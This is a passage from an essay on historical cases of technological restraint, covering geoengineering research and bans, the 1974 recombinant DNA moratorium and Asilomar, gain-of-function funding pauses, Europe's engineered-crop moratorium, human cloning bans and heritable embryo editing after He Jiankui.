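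The British government is instead paying for research through its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which runs a £56.8 million program to find out whether cooling the climate could ever be feasible and safe. In 2025 ARIA selected a handful of outdoor experiments, including pumping water onto Arctic sea ice to thicken it and spraying seawater to brighten clouds. Another would use a balloon to expose tiny samples of mineral dust to the stratosphere and bring them back without releasing any. ARIA says it allows outdoor work only where researchers can't answer the question with models. Australia also supports cloud-brightening tests over the Great Barrier Reef, so a government can arrange small tests if it wants them.

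American states have been moving the other way. Tennessee banned solar geoengineering in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. The University of Houston Law Center (2026) counted 133 bills in 38 states since 2023 against geoengineering, weather modification or both. In 2026 legislators in 29 states were considering such bills, though few have passed. Many supporters of the bills believe that the white trails behind airliners are part of a secret spraying program, which the EPA denies. Tennessee's ban also can't stop particles released in the stratosphere over Nevada from drifting over Tennessee. Alaska's lawmakers are turning away from a ban and toward permits, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Climate Permitting Works* (2026).

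### Arming the future

Crutzen's reason for breaking the taboo became the standard case for research. Countries ought to cut their emissions, but they have done too little and probably won't do enough. One day people may have to choose between a climate catastrophe and geoengineering, which would be the lesser evil. They will be able to make that choice only if scientists start work now. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner called this the "arm the future" argument and criticized it in an essay from 2010, *Is "Arming the Future" with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?*

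This argument is still used. Tracy Hester and Craig Segall, who wrote the Houston report, argue that research has "option value" because it lets people understand a tool before they need it, according to the University of Houston Law Center's *New UH Law Center Report Offers Safe Permitting Model* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists warns in *Conspiracy Theories Are Not a Good Reason to Ban Geoengineering Research* that state bans would remove a valuable option. Stardust's emergency brake applies the same idea to a product.

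The reasoning resembles the argument for automating work. In both cases, advocates treat a forecast of what people will do as a fact about the world and use it to justify something that would otherwise be hard to defend. The Mechanize founders predict what their rivals will do. People who want to arm the future with geoengineering predict that countries will fail to cut emissions, and many of them live in those countries or help to govern them.

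Gardiner's main complaint is that a government that says "we won't cut emissions, so we had better prepare" is describing its own choice as something outside its control. He adds that if one generation does push its descendants into such an emergency, it owes them far more than a research program, perhaps compensation or money to adapt. He also doubts that the research would go unused, because it creates institutions and careers that depend on going further. And he asks why governments too selfish to cut emissions would use geoengineering fairly.

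The first objection applies more strongly to a rich country's government than to a scientist in Ghana, who can do almost nothing about American or Chinese emissions and may reasonably want to know how spraying would affect West African rain. Stardust is a good example of the worry about momentum, because its investors get their money back only if someone buys its technology. But research sometimes ends in a decision to stop. The Arctic Ice Project, which wanted to spread tiny glass beads on sea ice to slow its melting, gave up amid concerns about the environment and about whether the beads could be deployed. Gardiner's essay is best read as an argument about what must accompany research, since refusing to do any would leave the same future generations to face the emergency without information.

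The "better us than someone worse" argument is also made about geoengineering. It holds that responsible countries must understand the technology before a reckless one uses it. This argument is becoming more common. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, finds that states and companies increasingly seem to want a strategic edge from geoengineering, while the rules have not kept up.

### Restraint or the lack of a customer

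Nobody has run a large test or tried to cool the planet. Researchers have published many more papers since 2006, and small releases have continued on and off. A Russian team sprayed aerosols near the ground in 2009, and a British researcher, Andrew Lockley, sent up a balloon with at most a few hundred grams of sulfur dioxide in 2022. The company Make Sunsets had also begun launching balloons by March 2023, when AI Impacts wrote that nobody was doing outdoor experiments of this kind, a claim that was true of universities.

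Restraint is clearly the better explanation for why the experiments stopped. SPICE and SCoPEx had money, staff and equipment, and neither needed a customer. They stopped because people objected and someone with the power to block them listened.

No government has tried to deploy geoengineering and then backed down, so nobody knows whether the biodiversity treaty would restrain one that wanted to. The simplest explanation for the lack of deployment is that no government has wanted it. The few countries able to cool the planet have had little to gain, and a government that took control of the climate could expect blame for any drought or flood that followed.

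AI Impacts thinks the two explanations are connected, since governments won't consider a technology that hasn't been tested outdoors, and opposition has prevented the tests. This is probably part of the explanation. But releasing two kilograms of dust over Sweden would not have brought anyone close to a working program, and even a decade of successful experiments could not have shown the US government how China would react. The opponents of SCoPEx probably did little more than delay some knowledge by several years.

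A buyer may soon appear. In October 2026 more than 250 people met in Reykjavik to discuss intervening in the climate, a subject most scientists once avoided, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). A few years earlier, hundreds of researchers had signed a call to end public funding for solar geoengineering research. Governments' attitudes may be changing too. Hiar reported that Cynthia Scharf, a former United Nations official, told a Washington workshop in September that the conversation was shifting, mostly in private, and that agriculture, trade, foreign and defense ministries were already interested. *Trump ally floats Republican pitch for sun-blocking technologies* (Hiar, 2026) reports that a former adviser to Donald Trump has argued that research on blocking sunlight could give fossil fuels a temporary lifeline. That would give an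 oil-producing country a motive beyond its small share of the global benefit. Portia Adade Williams, a Ghanaian researcher, thinks that if Trump wanted to do it, the United States could be heading to deployment within a week. An order could come that quickly, but a suitable fleet would take years to build.

Barnett and colleagues could fairly say that geoengineering falls outside their forecast, because a country that cools itself also cools its rivals and so gains no quick and overwhelming advantage over them. But they would then have to accept that a technology can be cheap, fast and worth trillions to the world, and still go unused for decades because no one in particular profits from going first.

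The stopped experiments are a better test of whether someone else will do it anyway. After SPICE ended in 2012, ten years passed before anyone in Britain released sulfur dioxide in the stratosphere, and that release used a single balloon. The startups came later still and did different work. SCoPEx was meant to measure how particles behave, while Make Sunsets sells credits and Stardust is developing a proprietary particle. Both startups existed before Harvard formally ended SCoPEx, so they can't simply have been filling the gap it left. To the extent that they have replaced it, they are less open about their work than a university would have been, and the people who stopped SCoPEx should count that as a drawback of their decision.

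## Pauses in laboratory genetic research

Unlike solar geoengineering, recombinant DNA had eager users from the start. In 1973 biologists found a simple way to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria, and any laboratory that learned the method could expect to make many discoveries. A year later, leaders of the field asked all researchers, themselves included, to postpone some of the experiments.

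### The letter of July 1974

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, had already stopped one of his own experiments voluntarily. He had planned to put genes from a monkey virus that can cause tumors into *E. coli*, a bacterium that laboratories use because it grows fast. Microbiologists who heard of the plan in 1971 pointed out that *E. coli* also lives in people's intestines, and Berg called off the experiment in early 1972 (Peterson 2010, *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*). Many people entering the field had trained as biochemists and had never learned how microbiologists avoid infecting themselves.

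In January 1973 about 100 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast, to discuss the dangers of working with viruses. They concluded that they knew very little. That year Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) showed how to copy foreign DNA using plasmids, small rings of bacterial DNA that can carry added genes. Other laboratories soon wrote to ask for plasmids. TIME's *DOOMSDAY* recounts that some of them were planning the kind of tumor virus experiment Berg had given up two years earlier, and Berg recalled being "really shocked."

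"Someone else will do it anyway" was therefore a fair description of what happened when Berg stopped alone, so he tried to get everyone to stop together. He headed a National Academy of Sciences committee on the hazards, and its eleven members, including Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, published a letter in *Science* on July 26, 1974.

In the letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists worldwide to defer two types of experiment. One might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. They asked only that scientists think carefully before putting other animal DNA into bacteria. The deferral was to last until the hazards were better evaluated or could be adequately contained. They also proposed an international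 meeting early the next year. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen.

Many scientists protested the moratorium on recombinant DNA research. But according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, it was the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science, and everyone observed it. Nobody inspected laboratories, so a secret violation might have gone undetected. But a violator could hardly have published the result, and publishing was the main reason to do the experiment.

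### Why they complied

Few laboratories could do this work in 1974, and they depended on one another for plasmids and enzymes. Several of the people who supplied these materials had signed the letter. Most American laboratories relied on grants from the same few public agencies, above all the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Britain's Medical Research Council told its laboratories to comply. Scientists who ignored the letter risked losing materials, money and the respect of the colleagues who would review their next paper.

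Complying required little sacrifice. The letter did not restrict most of the field's work, and the meeting to reconsider it was only about seven months away. There was no product to sell yet. The signatories were also the people with the most to gain from carrying on, so their public promise to stop gave others a good reason to believe that nobody would overtake them. If the scientists were in an assurance game, that promise gave them the confidence they needed to stop. These conditions all held at once in 1974, so it is hard to tell which mattered most.

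### Asilomar

Greenfieldboyce (2025) reported in *Scientists to meet 50 years after conference that set limits* that the international meeting opened at Asilomar on February 24, 1975, with about 150 scientists and a few lawyers and journalists. David Baltimore, one of the organizers who had invited them, announced at the start that they would not discuss altering human genes or making biological weapons. Ruling out these topics made agreement much easier, because it left only laboratory accidents, on which the people in the room could claim to be the experts. It also left unanswered the questions most likely to interest everybody else.

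Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers, told Michigan Public (2025) that the organizers had called the meeting because of the technique's dangers, but that the people who came were mainly excited about doing the research.

On the last day they agreed, with few dissenters, that most of the work should resume. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out the principle that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible, with stricter standards at the beginning and changes as people learned more. They described four levels:

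| Estimated risk | What it was for | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that scientists could assess and expected to be tiny | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New combinations unlikely to make the organism more harmful | Restricted access, no sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, safety cabinets for work that makes a fine spray |
| Moderate | A real chance of creating something that causes disease or ecological damage | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in, microbes that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
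| High | Possible severe harm to workers or the public | Airlocks, showers, treated air and waste, rigorously tested weakened microbes |

Three kinds of experiment remained off limits: those using DNA from highly dangerous germs, those using toxin genes, and those growing large batches of organisms that might make something harmful.

The participants had learned little about the hazards since July. Berg and colleagues wrote that very little was known about how laboratory bacteria survive outside, and even less about how added DNA would affect them. The pause ended because scientists had agreed on precautions, some of which did not yet exist. The scientists expected specially weakened bacteria "in the near future", but Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama needed more than a year to produce a strain that NIH would approve. Experiments that required such bacteria were therefore delayed for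 closer to two years than to seven months.

### Federal rules and a city's halt

NIH turned the Asilomar principles into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines kept four levels of physical containment, added a separate scale for weakened microbes and prohibited some experiments, including the deliberate release of recombinant organisms. An institution that broke them could lose its NIH funding. Private companies without NIH funding could legally ignore them, though most said they would comply.

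Despite the guidelines, some Harvard biologists objected to the university's plan to build a laboratory for moderate-risk work in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In July 1976, after two crowded public hearings, the city council halted all work at the two highest containment levels, which affected both Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A board of local citizens, none of whom worked on recombinant DNA, then spent months questioning scientists on both sides. In early 1977 the board recommended allowing the research with extra safeguards, and in February the council passed an ordinance to that effect, which also applied to companies.

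The halt lasted about seven months, about as long as the pause that followed Berg's letter, but people outside the field imposed it. They reached nearly the same conclusion as the scientists. Many biotechnology companies later settled in Cambridge, so local control evidently did not drive the industry away.

Meanwhile, the experts were becoming less worried. At a 1977 workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, specialists in infectious disease concluded that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into an epidemic germ by accident. Curtiss, who had once been among the most worried, came to the same view. NIH relaxed the guidelines at the end of 1978 and several more times afterward, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt from the strictest requirements. Members of Congress had introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate the research. Scientists lobbied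 against them, and none passed.

### The race to make human insulin

By 1977 genetic research had a potential commercial product in human insulin. People with diabetes injected insulin from pigs and cattle, and a company that could make the human version in bacteria stood to take over a large market. Three groups were competing to make it: one at UCSF, one at Harvard under Walter Gilbert, and Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded in 1976, two years after signing Berg's letter.

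In early 1977 a researcher at UCSF copied the rat insulin gene, a step toward copying the human one. The researcher used a plasmid that an NIH committee had approved but the agency had not yet certified. The team said there had been a misunderstanding. They destroyed the bacteria, repeated the work with a certified plasmid and announced their success in May. NIH certified the original plasmid in July. *Science* magazine revealed the breach that September, and a Senate committee held hearings. In a later patent dispute with the drug company Eli Lilly, a trial judge ruled that the university had concealed its use of the uncertified plasmid, but an appeals court reversed that ruling in 1997.

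The breach saved at most a few months, and nobody has suggested that it endangered anyone. But avoiding even that short a wait was reason enough for a leading laboratory to break the rules. In 1974 a scientist who held back lost some time on a paper, whereas by 1977 a delay could lose a laboratory one of the biggest prizes in biology and perhaps a valuable patent. Still, the team threw the bacteria away and started again, which suggests they thought breaking the rules could hurt them.

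Genentech worked with chemists at the City of Hope medical center near Los Angeles to build the human insulin gene from chemicals instead of extracting it from human cells. NIH's guidelines were much less strict about synthetic DNA. This distinction was reasonable because scientists feared that DNA from human cells might contain hidden viruses, while a synthetic gene contained only what the chemists had put in. At Asilomar, Berg and colleagues had already recommended lighter precautions for purified DNA with a known, harmless function.

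Gilbert's team used natural human DNA, so they needed a laboratory with the highest level of containment. In September 1978 they flew to one at Porton Down, a British military research center. After weeks of work there, they found that contamination had given them the rat gene again. By then Genentech had announced that it had made human insulin. Lilly won approval to sell it in 1982.

The rules certainly affected how the competitors worked, and they may have helped decide who won the race. Genentech might have come first even without them, since its method had other advantages. The rules didn't prevent the development of human insulin, and they probably didn't delay it much, because the group with the lightest restrictions won. Patients also had animal insulin in the meantime, so even a delay of a year or two would have done most of them little harm.

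### Restraint or self-protection

Biologists and historians returned to Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* reports that the historian Luis Campos, the meeting's lead organizer, laid out three competing accounts of what happened in 1975: scientists governed themselves responsibly, they needlessly disrupted their own research, or a self-serving elite tried to escape regulation.

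The complaint about needless disruption relies heavily on hindsight. Watson, who had signed the letter, soon regretted it, and the hazards turned out to be much smaller than people had feared. But Berg's committee could not have known that, and if one of the deferred experiments had been dangerous, a seven-month wait would have been a small sacrifice. Berg lived for decades with the question of whether he regretted speaking out, and Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) opens with him unwilling to answer it, given the threats of regulation and the political grandstanding that followed.

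The charge of self-protection has more merit. Scientists chose the participants, narrowed the agenda and wrote the recommendations, and the agency that enforced the resulting rules was also the field's main sponsor. Politically radical scientists at the time wanted the public to help decide which research should happen at all. Peterson contrasts them with reformists, who thought experts should take the lead and who largely prevailed.

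But people who only wanted to avoid outside control would hardly have announced in *Science* that their work might spread disease. The letter attracted the attention that led to the hearings in Cambridge and the bills in Congress. Peterson also finds that by 1973 scientists in the field broadly agreed that they could keep the public's confidence only by accepting some explicit government regulation of their laboratories. They seem to have wanted rules, provided they could help write them. On this evidence the pause was real restraint, though scientists may also have wanted to keep control, and it left them in charge of most later decisions.

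The rules that came out of the pause lasted for decades. In August 2026, NIH proposed replacing the guidelines, which it had introduced nearly 50 years earlier, with a new policy (*Request for Comment*, 2026). The draft would cover all biohazards and cut paperwork for low-risk work. The pause delayed the riskiest experiments for months or a couple of years, but it also led to the university safety committees that still exist today.

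An essay that the Center for Genetics and Society republished for the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar conference argues that self-regulation won scientists autonomy in the short run but "ultimately it has engendered reactive distrust." This is difficult to test, since people have had many other reasons to distrust biologists, including the dispute over where COVID-19 came from. Some participants at the anniversary meeting were ready to move on. *Fifty years after 'Asilomar,' scientists meet again to debate biotech's modern-day threats* (Cohen, 2025) reports that about 75 of them gathered on the beach at night and threw sand into a pit in a symbolic burial of the 1975 conference.

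### The pause on virus experiments

In late 2011 two laboratories, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, were preparing to publish experiments that had made a deadly bird flu virus able to spread between mammals. The researchers wanted to learn whether the same change could happen in nature. Critics feared that an accident could start the pandemic the research was meant to prevent. People often call such work gain-of-function research, though biologists also use the term for many harmless experiments.

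The scientists first tried Berg's approach. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes how 39 flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to stop for 60 days, then extended the pause to a year. Toward the end, Anthony Fauci, a senior NIH official, told a meeting that he expected researchers without NIH money to resume first, according to *The Scientist*. NIH funding had helped hold the 1974 pause together, but not all the researchers in 2012 had it.

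In 2014 American government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu samples and found forgotten vials of smallpox. That October the White House halted new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. The halt would last until the government adopted a new policy. Agencies could exempt work that was urgently needed for public health or national security.

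NIH first identified 18 projects that the halt might affect, according to HHS, its parent department. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reported that the final count was 21 and that NIH exempted 10 of them case by case, so about half of the projects stopped for the whole pause. The halt also affected research abroad. Ron Fouchier, who had led the Dutch experiments, had to shelve proposals that NIH had approved. In CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* (2017), Yoshihiro Kawaoka, his counterpart in Wisconsin, said his team would now propose experiments they could not do during the pause. For these projects, at least, both men had waited for American money instead of finding another funder.

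There is little evidence about laboratories that relied on other funds, and the most disputed case involved American money. NIH decided that the pause did not cover a grant under which the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China combined parts of different bat coronaviruses. When NIH renewed the grant, it decided that the review rules that had since replaced the pause did not apply either. Epstein thinks NIH was within its rights to make the later decision because the rules' wording left room for judgment, though he accepts that some people may disagree. NIH has said that the project's viruses were too different from the COVID-19 virus to have produced it. The case shows how much work can continue during a pause if the definition is narrow or vague.

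Officials spent three years on the new policy, holding two symposiums and commissioning a risk assessment of about 1,000 pages. The pause ended in December 2017, when HHS adopted a review process with eight criteria. As at Asilomar, people had agreed on a procedure without settling how dangerous the work was. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, called the process a small step forward but saw a flaw in the requirement that there be no safer way to answer the scientific question, because a researcher can always ask a question so specific that only the dangerous experiment will answer it.

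Reviewers then saw only four projects in seven years, by Epstein's count. HHS approved two with changes, funded only the less risky parts of a third and turned down the fourth. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said that their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Either many of them misunderstood the definition or most of the relevant work escaped review, and Epstein finds neither explanation reassuring.

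### The funding ban since 2025

A broader American policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research and gave officials 120 days to write a replacement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. NIH said it would accept no requests for exceptions, and it suspended more than 40 awards. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, found that at least 22 of those awards concerned tuberculosis, a disease few people had in mind during the earlier debate about pandemic flu.

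The replacement policy came in July 2026, almost eleven months late. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal agencies from funding dangerous gain-of-function research at home or abroad, and requires an independent board to review projects that might come close to it. It sets no date or condition for ending the ban. The 2025 suspension also continues until the review system is in place and the agencies have issued their own instructions, which are due by January 2027.

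The ban still does not cover laboratories that use only private money, and officials acknowledge that stopping them would take a new law. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favor tighter rules worry that the wording is too vague. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the ban would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

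The United States encouraged other countries to stop but did not wait for them. Acting alone makes more sense for laboratory accidents than for many other harms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each laboratory doing an experiment has a 1 percent chance of starting an outbreak. If a foreign laboratory will do the experiment regardless, an American laboratory that also does it raises the total risk to almost 2 percent, so staying out nearly halves the risk. The replacement argument applies only if the foreign laboratory would do the experiment because the American one had dropped it. In that case the risk moves abroad, and if the foreign laboratory has a 3 percent chance of starting an outbreak, the ban increases the total risk.

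## Pauses on engineered crops, human cloning and edited embryos

A biologist who puts off an experiment loses some months and perhaps a publication. A company with seed to sell, or a couple who want a child, can lose much more, and they don't all depend on the same few funders. Governments have still held back engineered crops in Europe, and the creation of cloned or gene-edited children almost everywhere.

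### How Europe stopped approving engineered crops

In the mid-1980s few Europeans knew what genetic engineering was, and Europe had almost no rules on engineered crops until 1990. Investors expected a new industry, and worldwide sales of engineered seed grew from about $75 million in 1995 to $2.3 billion in 1999. Two British supermarket chains stocked a purée made from engineered tomatoes. It was clearly labeled and cheaper than ordinary purée, and it sold well.

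Opposition to engineered food rose in Europe between 1996 and 1999, from 46 to 65 percent in France, from 33 to 51 percent in Britain and from 51 to 81 percent in Greece. In March 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with mad cow disease, after years of insisting that beef was safe. Engineered American soybeans began arriving later that year, mixed with ordinary ones, so shoppers couldn't avoid them. In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Mad cow disease and Dolly made official assurances about food and biology harder to believe, though neither had anything to do with soybeans.

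The protests were small. Activists blocked ships, pulled up trial crops and occupied an office of Monsanto, the largest engineered-crop company. Monsanto spent $5 million on a European advertising campaign in 1998 but failed to win people over. That March the British frozen-food chain Iceland dropped engineered ingredients, and most of the big European supermarkets had followed by the spring of 1999. Field trials fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, partly because researchers had to pay for guards and fences.

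Campaigners needed European governments to stop approvals. Ministers from the European Union's fifteen member states shared 87 votes, and approving a crop took 62, so any group with 26 could block approval by ministers. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg, which together had 30 votes, announced that they would hold up new approvals until the EU had rules for labeling engineered products and tracing them through the supply chain. The European Commission, the EU's executive, could approve a crop itself if the ministers were deadlocked. It had done so with an insect-resistant maize in January 1997, and Austria and Luxembourg had banned the maize within months. After 1998 the Commission mostly let applications sit. The result was a de facto moratorium, although no law forbade new crops.

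Scholars disagree about which of these pressures mattered most. The sociologists Rachel Schurman and William Munro, in *Fighting for the Future of Food* (2010), stress the supermarkets. A few chains sold much of the food under their own names, so a campaign that frightened one of them put pressure on the rest and on all their suppliers. But the Austrian ban came a year before the Iceland chain's decision, so the shops can't have started the change. Thomas Bernauer and Erika Meins, in *Technological Revolution Meets Policy and the Market* (2003), give more weight to Europe's divided system of government. One strict country could keep a product out, and companies facing a patchwork of bans came to prefer a single strict European rule. American campaigners had no such opening, because federal agencies had decided to treat engineered crops much like ordinary ones. This comparison suggests to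 me that votes mattered more than tactics, since protest worked where sympathetic governments had the power to block engineered crops.

### What the crop moratorium changed

The EU approved no engineered crop between October 1998 and May 2004. In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, whose panel ruled against the EU in 2006. The panel objected to the "undue delay" in handling applications and to national bans that were not based on a proper risk assessment. It did not decide whether the crops were safe, and it accepted that a government may require approval before anyone sells them.

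By then the moratorium was over. The labeling and tracing rules that the five governments had demanded took full effect in April 2004, and the Commission approved a sweet corn for import the next month. But in practice the restraint continued. Since 1998 the EU has approved only one more engineered crop for cultivation, a potato grown for starch, and the company behind it soon gave up on the European market. In 2015 the EU let countries refuse cultivation without proving a risk, and more than half of them did. By 2018 European farmers were growing roughly 100,000 hectares of engineered crops, nearly all in Spain, while American farmers grew about 75 million.

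Farmers elsewhere hardly slowed down, and the area planted with engineered crops worldwide grew from about 28 million hectares in 1998 to 81 million in 2004. Anyone who said in 1998 that the technology would spread whatever Europe did was right, but Europe still had a choice, as its refusal to grow the crops for more than twenty years shows.

It does not seem to have lost much by this. The US National Academies concluded in 2016 that national yields of maize, soybeans and cotton had not grown noticeably faster since American farmers adopted engineered varieties, although the crops saved some farmers labor and insecticide. Farmers in poorer countries with worse pests often gained more. Barnett and colleagues could say that the advantage was too small for the case to count against their forecast. That is reasonable now, but in the early 1990s investors in the industry expected a much larger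 advantage.

The EU has since relaxed its position on newer methods. According to the European Commission, a regulation on "new genomic techniques" entered into force on July 16, 2026, but the old rules apply until July 17, 2028. The regulation covers plants whose own DNA breeders have changed at chosen points, and plants with added genes from species they could cross with. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) explains that plants with a few changes that ordinary breeding could also have produced will be exempt from most of the old requirements. Plants with larger changes will still need a risk assessment and approval, and countries may ban their cultivation.

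The lighter procedure excludes plants that tolerate weedkiller or make a known insecticide. Most of the engineered crops that Europeans protested against in the 1990s had those traits, so the EU has eased its rules for the newer technology while keeping them for the older one. Breeders outside Europe didn't wait for this change, and The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* (2026) lists low-gluten wheat and drought-tolerant maize among the products already on sale or well advanced elsewhere.

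### Cloned children

To clone Dolly, scientists at the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh removed the nucleus from a sheep's egg, fused the egg with a cell from an adult ewe and implanted the embryo in another ewe. One of the 277 fused eggs produced a live lamb. A person cloned in this way would be roughly an identical twin of someone a generation older.

Politicians reacted within weeks. In March 1997 President Clinton barred federal money for cloning people and asked private laboratories not to attempt it. European countries opened a binding treaty against human cloning for signature in 1998, and Japan made it a crime in 2000. When an English court found a gap in Britain's law in November 2001, Parliament closed it in under three weeks. The US Congress never passed a ban. Hardly any of its members wanted cloned babies, but they could not agree on whether to also forbid cloning embryos for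 medical research.

The same dispute blocked a treaty at the United Nations. France and Germany proposed a worldwide ban on cloning children in 2001, and almost every government supported the aim. The United States and others insisted on also banning the cloning of embryos for research, which Britain and China rejected. In March 2005 the General Assembly settled for a nonbinding declaration asking countries to prohibit all forms of human cloning incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. It passed by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions.

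There is still no confirmed cloned child. Clonaid, a company linked to a religious sect that believes aliens created humanity, announced the birth of a cloned baby in December 2002 but never let anyone test its DNA.

Barnett and colleagues discount this record because a clone would take decades to give anyone a competitive advantage. They are right about the timing for a government hoping to copy its best scientists, and nobody knows how much of a scientist's talent a clone would inherit. But governments sometimes pursue distant rewards. They have funded research into fusion power since the 1950s and still have no fusion power station. Grieving parents and infertile couples were also more likely customers than governments. They would have a child in nine months, and a clinic could charge them immediately.

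Animal cloning is a better test, because many countries allow it. Companies clone pet dogs for about $50,000. In 2016 the Argentine polo player Adolfo Cambiaso won a major match riding six clones of the same mare, an advantage that took years rather than decades to gain. So people pay for cloning where it is legal and they see a use for it.

The bans are only part of the reason people have not been cloned. Breeders can accept many failed pregnancies and sick foals, but no decent clinic could accept the same outcomes for babies. The method also worked badly in primates for a long time. Researchers did not clone monkeys from body cells until 2018, when they got two surviving infants from 79 embryos, so cloning a person was probably not practical for much of the generation that Barnett and colleagues count. Most people who can't conceive also have alternatives, such as donated eggs or sperm.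 Human cloning is therefore a weak example of restraint, mainly because it was dangerous and few people wanted it, and less because the payoff was slow.

### The first edited children

Embryo editing attracts more interest because it might prevent disease. CRISPR, a tool that biologists adapted for gene editing in 2012, made it cheap to cut DNA at a chosen point. By 2015 a Chinese team had tried it on human embryos that could not have developed into babies. That December, Britain's Royal Society and the national science academies of the United States and China held a summit in Washington. Its organizers said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed that doing so was appropriate.

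The academies could not enforce this. A news report excerpted in Genetic Literacy Project's *International CRISPR summit ends in human genome editing slow down* (2015) predicted that scientists in most or all countries would probably accept the academies' moral authority, as they had after Asilomar. David Baltimore, who chaired the summit, had also helped run the Asilomar meeting.

The prediction held for almost three years, until November 2018. Just before a second summit opened in Hong Kong that month, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. The father had HIV, but clinics can already prevent infection in such cases by washing the sperm, so the girls had little to gain. The edits did not match the natural mutation that protects some people from HIV, and Wits University's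 *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) notes that there is no proof they worked. A third child was born later from the same project.

Chinese guidelines from 2003 prohibited what He Jiankui did but set no criminal penalty. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted him of practicing medicine illegally and sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan.

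### What the breach did to the norm

He Jiankui's case shows that a statement from academies can't bind a scientist who expects to become famous. His team wrote in their ethics application that they hoped to stand out in a competitive global effort to apply gene editing. Because almost all other laboratories were holding back, it was still possible to be first, which made going ahead more attractive to anyone who wanted that distinction.

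But a second scientist would run the same risk of prison for much less fame than the first. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to implant edited embryos. Russia's health ministry called the idea premature, and he is not known to have gone ahead. USC's *Build-A-Baby* describes He Jiankui's case as the only publicly known one in which edited embryos led to births. Thousands of fertility clinics can inject an egg, and the editing molecules are not expensive, so a lack of skill or money can't fully explain why nobody is known to have followed him in eight years, though someone may have done so secretly.

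The breach also led governments to tighten the law. China amended its criminal code, and since 2021 it has been able to imprison people for implanting edited embryos, for up to seven years in the worst cases. In a 2020 survey of national policies, *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, Françoise Baylis, Marcy Darnovsky and colleagues found relevant policies in 96 countries. Of these, 75 prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, five of them with some exceptions. None of the 96 expressly permitted it, and according to Wits University, no country had a law permitting it as of November 2026.

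Scientists' position became less clear. The organizers of the Hong Kong summit condemned the experiment but added that it was time to work out a responsible path toward clinical trials. Eighteen scientists and ethicists, including Eric Lander, Baylis, Paul Berg and two of the inventors of CRISPR editing, objected to this in *Nature* in March 2019. *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing* proposed that countries voluntarily pledge to allow no edited pregnancies for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could go ahead if it gave public notice, consulted others and had broad support at home. Baltimore, who had led the 1975 meeting with Berg, disagreed with him this time because he thought a moratorium too rigid.

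No government formally adopted the five-year plan. In May 2025, three organizations of scientists and companies that develop gene and cell therapies asked for a ten-year moratorium instead. They cited the lack of evidence that heritable editing is safe, its few uses and the lack of ethical agreement, according to ISCT (2025), one of the three. BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* notes that the call has no legal force. Still, an industry was asking for a ban on something it might one day sell. Its members, who mostly treat patients already born, would probably suffer if an edited baby fell ill and the public lost trust in all gene editing.

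### The companies

Several American start-ups attracted attention in 2025 by pursuing edited embryos anyway. Chase Denecke, who ran one of them, Bootstrap Bio, said the good it could do was to "speed up the development of this technology," according to NPR (2025). The founders of Mechanize say something close to this about automation. Bootstrap Bio and Manhattan Genomics both closed within months. An April 2026 report carried by the Center for Genetics and Society attributes both closures to money and internal conflict.

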